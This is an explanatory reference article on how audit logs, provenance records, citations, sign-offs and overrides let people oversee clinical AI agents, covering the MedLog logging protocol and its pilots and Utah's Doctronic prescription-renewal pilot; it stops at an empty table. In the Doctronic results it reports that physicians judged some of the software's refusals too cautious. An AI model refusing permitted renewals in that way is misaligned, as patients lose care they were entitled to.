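# Audit logs, provenance and citations as oversight tools for clinical AI agents

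## Clinical AI agents and the records used to oversee them

A clinical AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a clinical task in several steps, reading patient data and calling other software along the way. Only some agents wait for a clinician to approve each step. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Older clinical software mostly did one thing at a time, such as using a rule to flag two drugs that clashed or a statistical model to turn a patient's data into a risk score. An agent combines such steps. In *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, Dinc and Ardic (2026) describe an agent for optimising a patient's anticoagulation (blood-thinning treatment), which could fetch the guidelines, assess the bleeding risk, check for drug interactions and recommend a monitoring schedule. Their article is a viewpoint and does not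 measure how well such systems perform. They also reserve the word "agent" for systems that need explicit clinical approval for high-impact decisions, which is a narrower definition than the one used here.

Somebody has to be able to check a clinical AI agent's work. Nobody watches every step, so checking depends largely on records: logs of what the agent did, notes on where its information came from, citations, and entries showing which proposals people accepted or rejected. It is fairly easy to establish whether a hospital keeps these records, but harder to establish whether they help anyone catch errors.

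### An example, and the terms

Suppose a hospital doctor asks an agent to deal with a patient's low potassium. The agent opens the patient's chart in the electronic health record (EHR), the software a hospital or practice uses to keep patients' records and place orders. It reads the potassium result, the medication list and the creatinine value, a blood measure of kidney function. It searches the hospital's protocols for potassium replacement, drafts an order for tablets and shows the doctor the draft with a link to the protocol. She approves the order, and it goes to the pharmacy.

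Suppose the agent used Monday's creatinine, which was normal, although the laboratory had posted a newer, much worse value that morning. Failing kidneys clear potassium poorly, so a routine dose could push the level dangerously high. The outdated creatinine is the only error in the draft. The potassium is low, and the protocol does recommend that dose for patients with healthy kidneys.

A tool call is a request that the agent sends to other software, such as to open the laboratory results, search the protocols or create a draft order. An audit log is a time-stamped record of who or what did which action to which data. A good one would hold an entry for each tool call and another for the doctor's approval. A trace is the linked set of log entries from one agent run, from the doctor's request to the final order. Without a shared identifier to link them, an investigator has to search thousands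 of entries from the same morning and guess from the timestamps which creatinine lookup informed which order.

Provenance is the record of where a piece of information or an action came from and what happened to it along the way. For the creatinine figure, it would show roughly that the blood was sampled on Monday morning, the laboratory result came the same day, the agent retrieved it on Thursday at 10:42, and it was passed to the model unchanged. This would reveal the error. Unlike a trace, which follows one run in order, provenance follows one item back to its source, which may long predate the run.

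A citation is a narrower record that points the reader from a statement to the source said to support it. Here, it is the link to the potassium protocol. Many systems produce citations by retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and passes the results to the model, which answers from them. This gives readers real documents to open, but a real document may still fail to support the claim. Citation support means that the cited passage establishes the statement it is attached to. The protocol supports the dose for someone with healthy kidneys, but not for this patient. Citations also may not match provenance, because a model can write a link to a protocol that the software never retrieved. A reader would need the trace to find that out.

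The doctor's click is a sign-off, a person's recorded approval of an AI output before it takes effect. If she had noticed the date on the creatinine result and cancelled the order or reduced the dose, the record would contain an override, which is a person's recorded decision to reject, change or stop what the system proposed or did. Either entry would record her decision, but would not on its own show how carefully she had checked the order.

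### What the ordinary access log leaves out

Hospitals already keep audit logs. EHR software adds an entry when someone opens a chart, and a hospital can use those entries to check whether staff have looked at records without a legitimate reason. For the potassium order, the log might have three entries: the agent's account opened the patient's laboratory results at 10:42, the same account created a draft order at 10:43, and the doctor signed it at 10:45.

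All three lines are true, but they are nearly useless for finding the error. They do not show which model or version drafted the order. They also do not show what the model received, because the results page had both Monday's and Thursday's creatinine, and a record that the page was opened does not establish which value was used. They do not preserve the model's draft before the doctor edited it. If the agent works through the doctor's own account, the log may not even show that software was involved.

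Running the agent again would not reliably reproduce an input or output that was never recorded, because the patient's chart will have changed and the model may have too. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a white paper from Duke University's health policy institute and its hospital system, notes that frequent software updates can alter a tool's risks and that language models' outputs vary. The software therefore has to store the input and output when the agent runs. MedLog, a proposed standard record for each use of a medical AI model, is meant to do this. European and American law also impose logging duties.

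### Three uses of records

People consult these records for at least three purposes, and a record that serves one of them can be nearly worthless for the others.

The doctor with the draft order is checking before an action and may have half a minute. She needs the proposed order, the values behind it with their dates, and the source for the dose. The complete trace would hide the one date that matters among dozens of routine entries. Her situation also encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Joyce and colleagues recommend human review as a safeguard but call it "not foolproof" because of this bias. They add that hospitals may require review only for outputs that meet a risk threshold, in which case no one would check the agent's other outputs at this stage.

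A safety team looking for patterns across many cases needs the same few fields for every order, in a form it can count: model version, ward, patient group, what the clinician decided and how long the decision took. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a review that proposes a governance plan, lists override rates, user response time, alert volume and missing-data patterns among the indicators to watch, alongside error rates and safety events. If doctors begin to reject twice as many potassium orders in the week after a model update, a single doctor is unlikely to notice the change from her own patients. The team can notice it, but also needs to know how many orders the agent drafted to tell whether the rejection rate has risen.

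Autonomy removes some of this material. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses software that reports normal films without a radiologist. Once radiologists no longer take part in the reporting, a hospital can't audit discrepancies in the traditional way. The article suggests that radiologists report a random selection of the films the software classified as normal, which would provide human judgements for comparison. An agent that acts without approval likewise produces no sign-offs and few overrides, so a hospital that wants to know the agent's error rate has to obtain human judgements separately.

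The third purpose is reconstructing one case after harm. An investigator, perhaps working with the vendor's engineers, needs everything about a single patient's case: the full trace, the model version, the exact input, and the screen as the doctor saw it. Someone must have kept these records for months or years. The investigator may not even know at first that AI was involved. Joyce and colleagues observe that patients and families are often the first to detect harm, but that AI tools are largely invisible to them, so a complaint may never mention one. Clinicians can also attribute an event to the wrong cause.

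Duke Health added an AI flag to its existing safety reporting system. When someone filing a report sets the flag, a clinical reviewer for AI and a monitor from the governance team join the people responsible for the tool in working out the root cause. The reviewer documents the severity, the cause and the steps taken, including for near misses, where an error stopped short of causing harm. Dashboards then count events by tool, severity and location, so staff can look for patterns across individual investigations. The white paper describing this process gives no data on whether it has reduced harm.

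The usual monitoring schemes tend to put little emphasis on reconstructing what an agent did in a particular case. Dinc and Ardic, for instance, distinguish checks within a patient encounter, operational monitoring of measures such as override frequency, and surveillance after deployment for declining performance. The last two are ways of finding patterns. Dinc and Ardic do ask for auditable logs, but a hospital could build all three levels from summary statistics and still be unable to tell which creatinine value the agent used on a given day.

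### Five conditions for a useful record

A record can make oversight effective only if it meets all five conditions below. Each condition is listed with an example of its failure from the potassium case. This test was developed for this reference and is not an established standard. Later sections apply it to particular logs, rules and experiments.

1. The software captured the event. *Failure:* the log shows that the agent opened the results page but not which creatinine value it took.
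2. The record is accurate. *Failure:* the log names the model version that the hospital installed, although the vendor replaced it overnight.
3. Someone examines the record in time. *Failure:* a pharmacist reviews the agent's orders every Monday, and by then the patient has had four days of tablets.
4. That person can recognise an error from it. *Failure:* the doctor sees "creatinine normal" with no date.
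5. The finding changes something. *Failure:* three doctors reject the same faulty kind of order, and nobody tells the team that maintains the agent.

All five conditions must hold for oversight to work, so moderate reliability in each gives poor reliability overall. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). This figure is only an illustration, since real failures are surely not independent, but it suggests why better logging may do little by itself. Logging mainly affects the first two conditions, while the other three depend on staffing, how a screen presents information, and who has the authority to change or stop the tool.

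What counts as "in time" depends on the use. For the doctor approving an order, it means before the order reaches the pharmacy. A team watching for patterns may have a week or a month, depending on how much harm the fault could do meanwhile. An investigator starts after the harm has occurred, so for her it means before the same fault affects another patient.

### How widely hospitals use clinical AI, and how much they monitor

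Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed the answers of 2,203 hospitals to a 2025 survey by the American Hospital Association. They found that about 81% of hospitals used AI of some kind. 77% used generative AI, which writes new text or other content, and 69% used predictive AI, which estimates things like the risk of readmission. The most common use was ambient documentation (73%), in which software drafts the visit note from a recording of the visit, and 54% of hospitals used AI for clinical decision support.

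Hospital use of generative AI roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, slightly slower growth than the headline figures suggest. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reported generative AI in 31.5% of hospitals in 2024, counting only tools integrated with the EHR. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61%. In a survey by the American Medical Association (2026), 81% of physicians said they used AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023, most commonly to summarise medical research and document care. These figures do not measure the use of agents, which were not among the sixteen specific uses of AI listed in the hospital questionnaire.

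The national figures on monitoring are older and cover only predictive AI. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 79% of the hospitals using such models in 2024 evaluated or monitored at least some of them after putting them into use. Only 58% did so for all or most of their models, and 18% of respondents did not know. Everson and colleagues used the same survey with a somewhat larger group of hospitals using predictive AI and found that 53.3% did so for most or all models. They also found that 32.6% of these hospitals neither tested most of their models for accuracy or bias on local data nor monitored most of them afterwards.

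These are self-reports, usually from a hospital's head of information technology, and only about half of the hospitals replied. They also don't show what a "yes" means in practice, so a hospital can truthfully answer "yes" and still fail the third condition. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, found that most institutions monitored by ad hoc methods. A chief medical informatics officer at a major academic centre recalled that some five years earlier nobody there had monitored anything, and that the first rule was to "just check it once a year at least for right now". *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study in radiology, similarly describes current practice as a mix of informal user feedback, retrospective audits and adverse event reports, which may miss emerging problems.

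Weak monitoring does not seem to have kept hospitals from adopting newer tools, either. Everson and colleagues found that 40.4% of hospitals that monitored most or all of their predictive models already used generative AI in 2024, compared with 39.4% of those that monitored fewer or none. Predictive models are probably also easier to oversee. A hospital can check a readmission forecast against whether the patient came back, without knowing much about how the model produced it. A drafted order or note often has no later outcome to check it against, in which case the reviewer has to rely on a record of what the model received and wrote.

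## MedLog: a standard record for each use of a medical AI model

The potassium error was hard to trace because no log had kept the model's input. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes that hospitals always keep this input. Its protocol, MedLog, creates one record each time a person or program calls a medical AI model. The call might come from a doctor typing a question, an overnight job that scores every patient on a ward, or one agent consulting another. The current version of the paper is longer and includes pilots at four sites, with data into February 2026.

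*MedLog* (2026), a short notice from Zitnik Lab, the Harvard group that helped lead the work, describes the protocol as "validated" across those pilots. The pilots show that hospitals can produce such records and learn from them, but they did not test whether the records make care safer.

MedLog is modeled on syslog, a protocol that servers, network devices and programs from many companies use to send short event messages to a central logging server. Each message has a header with the time, machine, program and severity code, followed by structured data and free text. An engineer tracing an outage can line up entries from a firewall and a database without first learning each vendor's log format. Medicine has no such common format for AI. Noori and colleagues point out that model cards, in which developers describe a model's design, test results and limits, do not cover what happens after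 deployment.

MedLog records contain patients' health information, so they need encryption, which syslog doesn't provide by default. They also take up much more space, which the paper estimates at gigabytes to terabytes per hospital per day, compared with kilobytes to gigabytes for syslog.

### The nine fields

| Field | What it holds | In the potassium case |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Times of the model call and of input retrieval, server, protocol version, identifiers | Thursday, 10:42 |
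| Model | Model and version, with links to its documentation | The language model that drafted the order |
| User | The software that made the call and, where possible, the person behind it | The agent, working for the doctor |
| Target | The patient, insurance claim or other thing the output concerns | The patient |
| Inputs | Prompt, instructions and data, or pointers to them | Potassium, medication list, Monday's creatinine |
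| Artifacts (optional) | Retrieved documents, agent steps, reasoning text, uncertainty estimates | The protocol that the search returned |
| Outputs | What the software showed to a person | The draft order and its link |
| Outcomes | Later clinical actions and results, where someone can link them | The signed order, the next potassium level |
| Feedback | Users' ratings and comments | A remark that the dose looked high |

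With this record, an investigator could find Monday's creatinine result in the inputs, but she would still have to notice that it was from Monday. The header records when the software retrieved the data, which was Thursday morning. Unless the prompt also included the date of the blood sample, a hurried reader could mistake the retrieval time for the sample time.

A more basic limitation for agents is that each MedLog record covers one model call. Agents look up laboratory results and place orders through tool calls, which happen between model calls. A hospital can store tool calls as artifacts, but the artifacts field is optional. According to the paper, many hospitals will probably fill it only at random, when something looks risky, or for a while after a major update. The outcomes field may show that an order went through, but it is filled only "when feasible". A hospital could therefore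 follow the protocol and still have no entry for the agent sending the order to the pharmacy. An agent that acts on its own needs a stricter rule about what to log at each step.

### How messages build a record

The information for one record arrives over hours or days, so the software sends it in pieces. When the model call begins, a first message records the header, model, user, target and inputs. Later messages refer to the first and add to the record. In the potassium case, the draft order would follow within seconds, the doctor's comment perhaps that afternoon, and the next potassium level the day after. The first message goes out before the model has answered, so a crash leaves a record with inputs but no output, and the hospital can count such failures.

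Zitnik Lab's *MedLog API Specification (0.0.1)* sets the format for these messages and defines one type each for the start, an artifact, an output, an outcome and feedback. All are write-once, so if a laboratory corrects a result, the software has to send a new message, and the old one stays.

MedLog uses identifiers to link related messages. Every message has its own event identifier. It can also carry a parent identifier, which points to the earlier event it expands on, and a run identifier, which stays the same throughout one run. For example, an agent might call its model once to decide which data to fetch, once to read the protocol and once to draft the order. If all the messages from those calls share a run identifier, an investigator can retrieve them with one search and use the parent identifiers to put them in order, which gives the trace of the run.

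However, the specification requires only the event identifier. The paper also treats identifiers for a whole run as optional, which is reasonable for a standalone risk score. If an agent's developers leave them out, its MedLog messages are still valid, but an investigator has to guess from timestamps which messages belong to the same run. A hospital that wants traces would have to require the other identifiers itself, probably in its contract with the vendor.

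Hospitals can start logging without waiting for vendors to build it in. Noori and colleagues suggest placing the logging software at a gateway that all model calls pass through, where it can copy each request and answer. Similar software can wrap an agent's tool calls. A device with a poor connection can store records locally and send them later. A clinic with few resources can start by recording only the header, model and outputs, though its records would then lack the input that mattered in the potassium case.

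A gateway gives the hospital a record that does not depend on the vendor's account of events. However, it does not record a doctor's use of a chatbot on her own phone, a limitation noted in the paper. It can also log the wrong version of a model if the vendor replaces the model but keeps the old name.

### What the pilots found

| Site | What the AI model did | Days | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
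| Bern | Warned of organ failure in intensive care | 114 | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Warned of worsening tetanus | 289 | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Answered questions for a sepsis quality report | 89 | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Predicted missed appointments | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

The Bern pilot produced the most useful findings. BEACON, an alarm system in the intensive care unit of the city's university hospital, predicts circulatory or respiratory failure. It recalculates each patient's risk every five minutes, and the software stored a MedLog record each time. Staff had complained about frequent alarms just after admission, and the records showed that 16.5% of all alarms came in a patient's first hour in the unit. Alarm rates in that hour were similar for patients who later deteriorated and patients who stayed stable, so the early alarms did little to distinguish them.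 Doctors are also usually at the bedside during that hour. The team therefore stopped sending them BEACON's alarms in the first hour.

That is the only change of practice the paper reports from any of the pilots. It meets the fifth condition, that a finding changes something, although staff had already noticed the problem and the log provided the measurement. The paper gives no figures for what followed. The rule plausibly spared doctors some pointless alarms, but it may also have delayed help for a patient who was deteriorating on arrival, which would need checking.

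The other main finding in Bern, which nobody at the bedside could have spotted, was that BEACON gave lower risk scores when a patient's laboratory data were old. Among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, Noori and colleagues found that the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last laboratory measurement was under two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. Doctors order a lactate test, a blood test for poor circulation, when they are worried about a patient, and BEACON appears to have learned to associate a recent test with danger and an old one with safety. A doctor who saw the score fall might conclude that the patient was recovering when the data were only out of date.

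BEACON's developers had tested for this effect before deployment and found it minor, but their test left out moments when lactate or blood pressure readings were missing, which is when the problem is worst. The size of the drop warrants some caution because it comes from comparing different moments, and partly different patients, grouped by the age of their results. Patients who go a day without a test may differ in other ways. Still, every patient in the comparison was within hours of deteriorating, and 0.01 is a dangerously reassuring score for such a patient. The paper does not report a correction to the model.

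In the Bern records, the chance of a lactate test was 74% in the four hours after a new alarm for circulatory failure, compared with 60% around randomly chosen moments without an alarm. Doctors may have been responding to the alarm, or they may have seen the same deterioration that set it off. The model also predicted circulatory failure less well for women (AUROC 0.81) than for men (0.87). AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen case with the event above one without it; guessing would give 0.5. An automatic check on the gap between the sexes briefly crossed its warning line in February 2026. Interpreting that warning took knowledge, and the team concluded that small numbers of patients were the likely reason.

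In New York, Mount Sinai Health System used a model from Epic Systems, a large EHR vendor, to predict which patients would miss appointments. The model's overall AUROC was a modest 0.646. It predicted that 31.7% of patients would miss evening appointments, but 58.5% did. Evening clinics had a different mix of patients, with women's health making up 42.2% of appointments compared with 5.9% at other times. Predictions also got worse during storms and heat waves. No single record would have revealed these problems, because one missed appointment by a patient with a 30% predicted risk is not evidence of a fault. Analysts found the problems by grouping thousands of predictions and comparing them with actual attendance. They used eight months of archived records, so the pilot does not show how quickly a hospital would have caught them in normal operation.

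In the Vietnamese pilot, the software created a MedLog record only when the model sent an alert, although the protocol calls for a record of every model call. The model read pulse signals from a sensor worn by tetanus patients and sent an alert when the estimated probability of severe disease passed 50%. An analyst can use such a log to study false alarms, and the team found many alerts during recovery, a phase that was scarce in the training data. But a missed deterioration leaves no record, so the log fails the first condition for the errors most likely to hurt someone.

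Alerts in that pilot went to a study clinician who had no part in the patients' care and who recorded a judgement on many of them in the feedback field. For one patient the team examined closely, the clinician dismissed or doubted five alerts in the six hours before the disease reached its most severe grade. A recorded override is therefore evidence of what a person thought at the time, which can be wrong, and an analyst who counted all five alerts as model errors would have misjudged the model.

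### Agreement is not accuracy

The pilot at the University of California San Diego was the only one to log a large language model. It used Llama 3.1, a small open model, to answer 17 of the questions in SEP-1, a measure American hospitals use to report their sepsis care to a federal agency. SEP-1 takes 63 steps of chart review. The system put each question to the model seven times and took the majority answer. MedLog recorded every attempt, so the team could measure how often the answers matched.

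On average, 95.4% of pairs of answers agreed. This is a strict measure, since one different answer among seven lowers agreement to 71% (15 of 21 pairs). The answers always agreed on whether a patient was pregnant, but agreed less often on whether a note described an infection (86.4%) or severe sepsis (88.4%), which take more interpretation.

Agreement between runs does not measure accuracy, since a model that makes the same mistake seven times scores 100%. If every run of the potassium agent had received Monday's creatinine, all of them would probably have proposed the same dangerous dose. Disagreement is more informative, because when answers conflict at least one must be wrong, and a hospital could send those questions to a person. To estimate how often the model is right, someone has to compare its answers with the chart.

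### What the pilots did not test

No pilot tested whether logging protects patients. That would require comparing the number of missed deteriorations, wrong orders or deaths on wards where someone reviews the logs with the number on similar wards where nobody does. The people who proposed MedLog also ran the pilots and chose which analyses to report.

The Bern pilot was part of a randomised trial. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *ICU Background Early Awareness for Critical deterioratiON (BEACON)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, the trial compares parts of the intensive care unit that have BEACON with parts that have standard care only, and plans to enrol 1,962 patients. The MedLog records came only from patients in the BEACON group, so the trial will provide evidence on whether the alarms help but can't separate out any effect of logging them. BiotechHunter's *ICU Background Early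 Awareness for Critical deterioratiON*, another copy of the entry, says the main data collection is planned to finish in May 2027.

San Diego also has a trial that comes closer to testing what happens when findings reach the right person. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* describes how 66 emergency physicians were randomised to the usual process or to targeted feedback. In the feedback group, a language model judged whether each patient's care had met SEP-1, and the physician received the result around the time of discharge. HospiMedica's *AI System Enables Real-Time Sepsis Quality Assessment and Improves Adherence* (2026), a trade-press account, reports that compliance with SEP-1 improved. Compliance means that staff took the prescribed steps, so this result doesn't show that more patients survived. The trial also did not test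 MedLog, and its records described the physicians' work rather than the AI's. It suggests that timely feedback about their own cases can change what clinicians do, a question on which the MedLog pilots offer little evidence.

None of the four pilots logged an agent that acts on patients. The San Diego pilot came closest because its system searched notes and called a model many times per patient, but it produced a quality report. Noori and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave it to future work to show that MedLog can log generative and agentic systems. They write in the abstract that MedLog supports detailed traces of agents, but this describes its design rather than a result from the pilots.

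### Who reads two hundred thousand records?

If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per record, the 223,840 records from Bern, which cover 212 patients in one intensive care unit, would take about 1,865 hours, or 47 forty-hour weeks. The New York records would take over 24,000 hours, or around twelve years of full-time work. Nobody is going to do this, so most records will never be read by a person.

A hospital can read a random sample instead. If a fault appears in a fraction p of all records, the chance that one randomly chosen record is free of it is 1 − p, and the chance that n such records are all free of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the sample contains at least one faulty record is therefore

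1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one record in a thousand has a fault (p = 0.1%), a sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty record. Reading the sample would take 25 hours, which a hospital could manage. For a fault ten times rarer, the same chance requires about 30,000 records and 250 hours.

The 95% is the chance that the sample contains at least one faulty record. The reviewer must also recognise the fault. If she recognises half of the faulty records, the effective frequency is 0.05%, and the chance of catching at least one drops to about 78%. If the records show "creatinine normal" with no date, she may recognise none, in which case a larger sample won't help.

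How she draws the sample also matters. If one record in a thousand at Bern is affected, that is about 224 records, which at five-minute intervals could all come from less than nineteen hours of one patient's stay. A random draw of roughly 3,000 records from the whole log has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But it is more natural to read a few patients' charts from start to finish. Three average patients in Bern also have roughly 3,000 records between them, and the chance that one of the three is the affected patient is about 1.4%.

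Sampling suits faults that are visible in a single record, such as an outdated result in a prompt. It would have been nearly useless for the evening appointments in New York, which made up 0.07% of the records, because a random sample of 3,000 would include about two of them. Finding that sort of fault requires software that compares groups across all the records.

The paper's supplement describes how Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, monitored the inputs to a model that predicted hospital admissions. In mid-2023 the monitoring software flagged a shift in the values of one blood test without anyone having to read individual records, and people then traced the shift to a new test kit that laboratories had adopted that March. The shift had only a small effect on patients' risk scores, and the monitoring was Clalit's own rather than a MedLog pilot. Noori and colleagues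 would go further and have AI "supervisor agents" read the logs and refer suspicious cases to experts. This would make it feasible to go through every record, but the hospital would need to know how often the agents miss problems, which requires people to review cases the agents cleared.

### Privacy, storage and the watching of staff

A log that stores full prompts duplicates much of the medical record, which gives thieves and curious employees another place to find patient data. Noori and colleagues recommend that hospitals protect MedLog as strictly as the EHR, limit access by role and keep full records in-house. They also propose storing references instead of raw data, as Bern did by having each record point to the relevant cells of the hospital's database.

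A reference in the log is useful only if it keeps pointing to the same data. If it points to "latest creatinine" instead of a specific result, an investigator who follows it after a new, alarming result has arrived will see that value and may think the agent ignored it. The paper therefore calls for stable identifiers that let someone retrieve the original input later, which means the hospital must also keep the old data.

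The paper is less clear about what patients may see. It suggests keeping MedLog outside the legal medical record, but elsewhere suggests adding MedLog records to the health data that patients can download. If MedLog is kept outside the legal record, a patient who suspects that software contributed to her injury might have trouble finding out whether it did.

Storage costs will rise with agents, because one request can set off dozens of model and tool calls. The MedLog proposal is to keep full traces during pilots and after updates, then store only a sample or the cases selected by a risk rule. Retention would also be tiered, with summaries kept longer than the detailed artifacts. According to the supplement, risk-based capture favours cases somebody already regards as unusual. BEACON's stale-data fault produced low scores, so a rule that kept only high-risk predictions would have discarded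 the evidence. Storing a random sample alongside the flagged cases would guard against this. Tiered retention can also lose evidence, because a family may complain after the hospital has deleted the input and kept only the summary. Legal minimum retention periods, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, limit how soon a hospital may delete some logs.

The paper's weakest answer is to the objection that MedLog could be used against staff. MedLog can identify a clinician by her professional number and store what she did after seeing an output. These records are valuable for learning whether clinicians notice errors, but hospitals could just as easily use them to rank or discipline staff. The paper recommends presenting MedLog as a shared tool for learning and giving clinicians a strong voice in the bodies that govern it. These measures are sensible, but they depend on the goodwill of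 whoever runs the hospital, and the paper proposes no specific ban on using the records in disciplinary cases.

Fear of such uses could also distort the data. Noori and colleagues warn that people may start to work towards what the log measures, and they want hospitals to set their analysis and accountability plans in advance. The Vietnamese pilot counted an alert as "handled" if the clinician interacted with it and as "ignored" otherwise. A nurse who expects her manager to see her ignored alerts has a good reason to click on every alert, whether or not she has looked at the patient.

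## A prescription-renewal agent: what to record at each step

None of the models in the MedLog pilots could act on a patient. But since January 2026, Utah has allowed a chatbot run by the company Doctronic to handle residents' requests for prescription renewals, from the first question to the message to the pharmacy. In the first phase, a physician must approve every renewal. The state plans to remove this requirement in stages, after which officials would depend mostly on records to find out what the software had done.

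State law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a company and the relevant regulator to waive such a rule for a limited time so the state can see how a product performs. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is still headed "Draft".

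### What the software may do, and who checks it

Doctronic's software may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The agreed list has about 190 drugs and no controlled substances.

A patient first proves her identity through an outside verification company and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and reads the drug and dose. It then queries Surescripts, a national network for prescription data, in case the dose has since changed. Next, the chatbot asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and whether she has had the blood tests her treatment requires. The software must pass the case to a physician if it finds conflicting information or the case falls outside its guidelines. The patient or the pharmacist can also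 ask for a physician.

The chatbot has to rely on what she says about the blood tests, because Surescripts records what pharmacies dispensed but has no reliable laboratory results. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what else may be missing, including blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and hospital discharge notes. It concedes that these gaps matter most for patients with chronic disease, like Doctronic's. Even so, the office recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their EHR. It argued that pharmacists and telehealth doctors often renew prescriptions with no more information than Doctronic has, and that a strict rule would exclude many people without a regular doctor, a group that includes about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate.

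The office also argued that the drug list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list appears to include some. It has lisinopril, for high blood pressure, and furosemide, for fluid retention, and doctors normally check potassium and kidney function in patients who take either. The same memorandum proposes a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, another drug on the list.

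The agreement sets out three phases of review. In Phase One, which was to cover the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In Phase Two, covering the next 1,000, the software sends the renewal and a physician reviews it afterwards. In Phase Three, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. The state has since changed the first threshold. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now moves to Phase Two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

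The new threshold is stricter, but a fault that affects one renewal in 500 has only about a 39% chance of turning up among 250 prescriptions (1 − 0.998²⁵⁰).

Every renewal carries a physician's name in all three phases. The office says a physician approves it "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system", so from Phase Two onwards a pharmacist can't tell from the name whether that physician has seen the case. Doctronic must at least label each renewal as coming from an AI system.

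### What Doctronic has to record and report

Doctronic committed in the agreement to log "every decision point in the AI system" and make the log available for review. The agreement does not define a decision point, list the fields to record, say how long the log must be kept or name anyone who will read it. Doctronic could log "safety questions: passed" and discard the patient's answers without clearly breaking this commitment.

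Two other clauses widen the gap. Doctronic may store patient data only as long as continuity of care and quality assurance require, which protects privacy but could justify early deletion. The state also exempted the software from a telehealth rule that requires providers to create and maintain medical records and make them available to patients.

The reporting duties are more specific. Each month Doctronic must tell the office how many renewals the software accepted and refused, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. It must also report complaints, its physicians' observations and redacted excerpts from a random sample of cases. The excerpts are the closest thing to a trace that the office routinely receives, and their value depends on how much of each case Doctronic includes.

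Doctronic must report harm from a renewal if the company "becomes aware" of it. A low count of reported harms is weak evidence of safety, because the hospital that treats a patient may never learn that software renewed her prescription.

### The published results

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, its page on the pilot's progress, that it had received two monthly reports and had heard of no serious safety incidents. Outside testers who attacked the system had found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

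In May, the state published figures for the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Where the first physician asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of them found the renewal appropriate. The software declined to renew in the remaining 28% of all cases. Physicians agreed with 69% of those refusals and considered the rest too cautious.

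The second review could only raise the agreement rate. The second physician saw only the cases the first had doubts about, so she could agree with the software but could not object to a renewal the first had accepted. Sending her some of the accepted cases too would have given a fairer estimate.

A larger problem is that the physicians, who worked for Doctronic, judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If that information lacked a dangerous potassium result, the software and both physicians could agree on a harmful renewal, and the state would count it as a success. The American College of Physicians objected in a June 2026 letter that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, an independent evaluation has begun. To learn about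 safety, the evaluators would have to go beyond recalculating the percentages and obtain the patients' laboratory results and some account of what happened to the patients afterwards.

In a letter of 20 April 2026, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for a halt and said it had learned of the agreement only after the fact. The state refused the next day, saying that a physician was approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). In July, a physician was still approving every renewal, but the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026).

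The agreement's first year ended in October, and any continuation needed a new decision from the office. On 4 November HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported that the state had kept the programme and dropped flecainide, for abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets, from the list. HealthDay did not mention a formal extension or a move to Phase Two.

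### A constructed example: the lisinopril renewal

Utah's documents don't specify what a log of "every decision point" should contain. The example below answers that question for a hypothetical agent, not for Doctronic's software. An ordinary clinic has given the agent access to the EHR and lets it send routine renewals without prior approval.

A 67-year-old man asks for another 90 days of lisinopril. The drug lowers blood pressure but makes the kidneys retain potassium, and too much potassium can cause a fatal heart rhythm. His last routine potassium test, on 12 March, was normal at 4.4 mmol/L. On Sunday 7 June he went to an urgent care centre with a stomach illness, and a test there gave 5.9, well above the usual upper limit of about 5. Both results are in his record when he asks for the renewal on Tuesday morning, but the agent finds only the one from March.

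Laboratories file potassium under one code when they measure it in serum or plasma and under another when they measure it in whole blood. The urgent care centre used a whole-blood analyser, but the agent searched only for the serum code, so it missed the result. The agent sends the renewal, and a pharmacist who can see the clinic's results stops it two hours later.

| Step | Log entry | What an investigator could not answer without it |
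|---|---|---|
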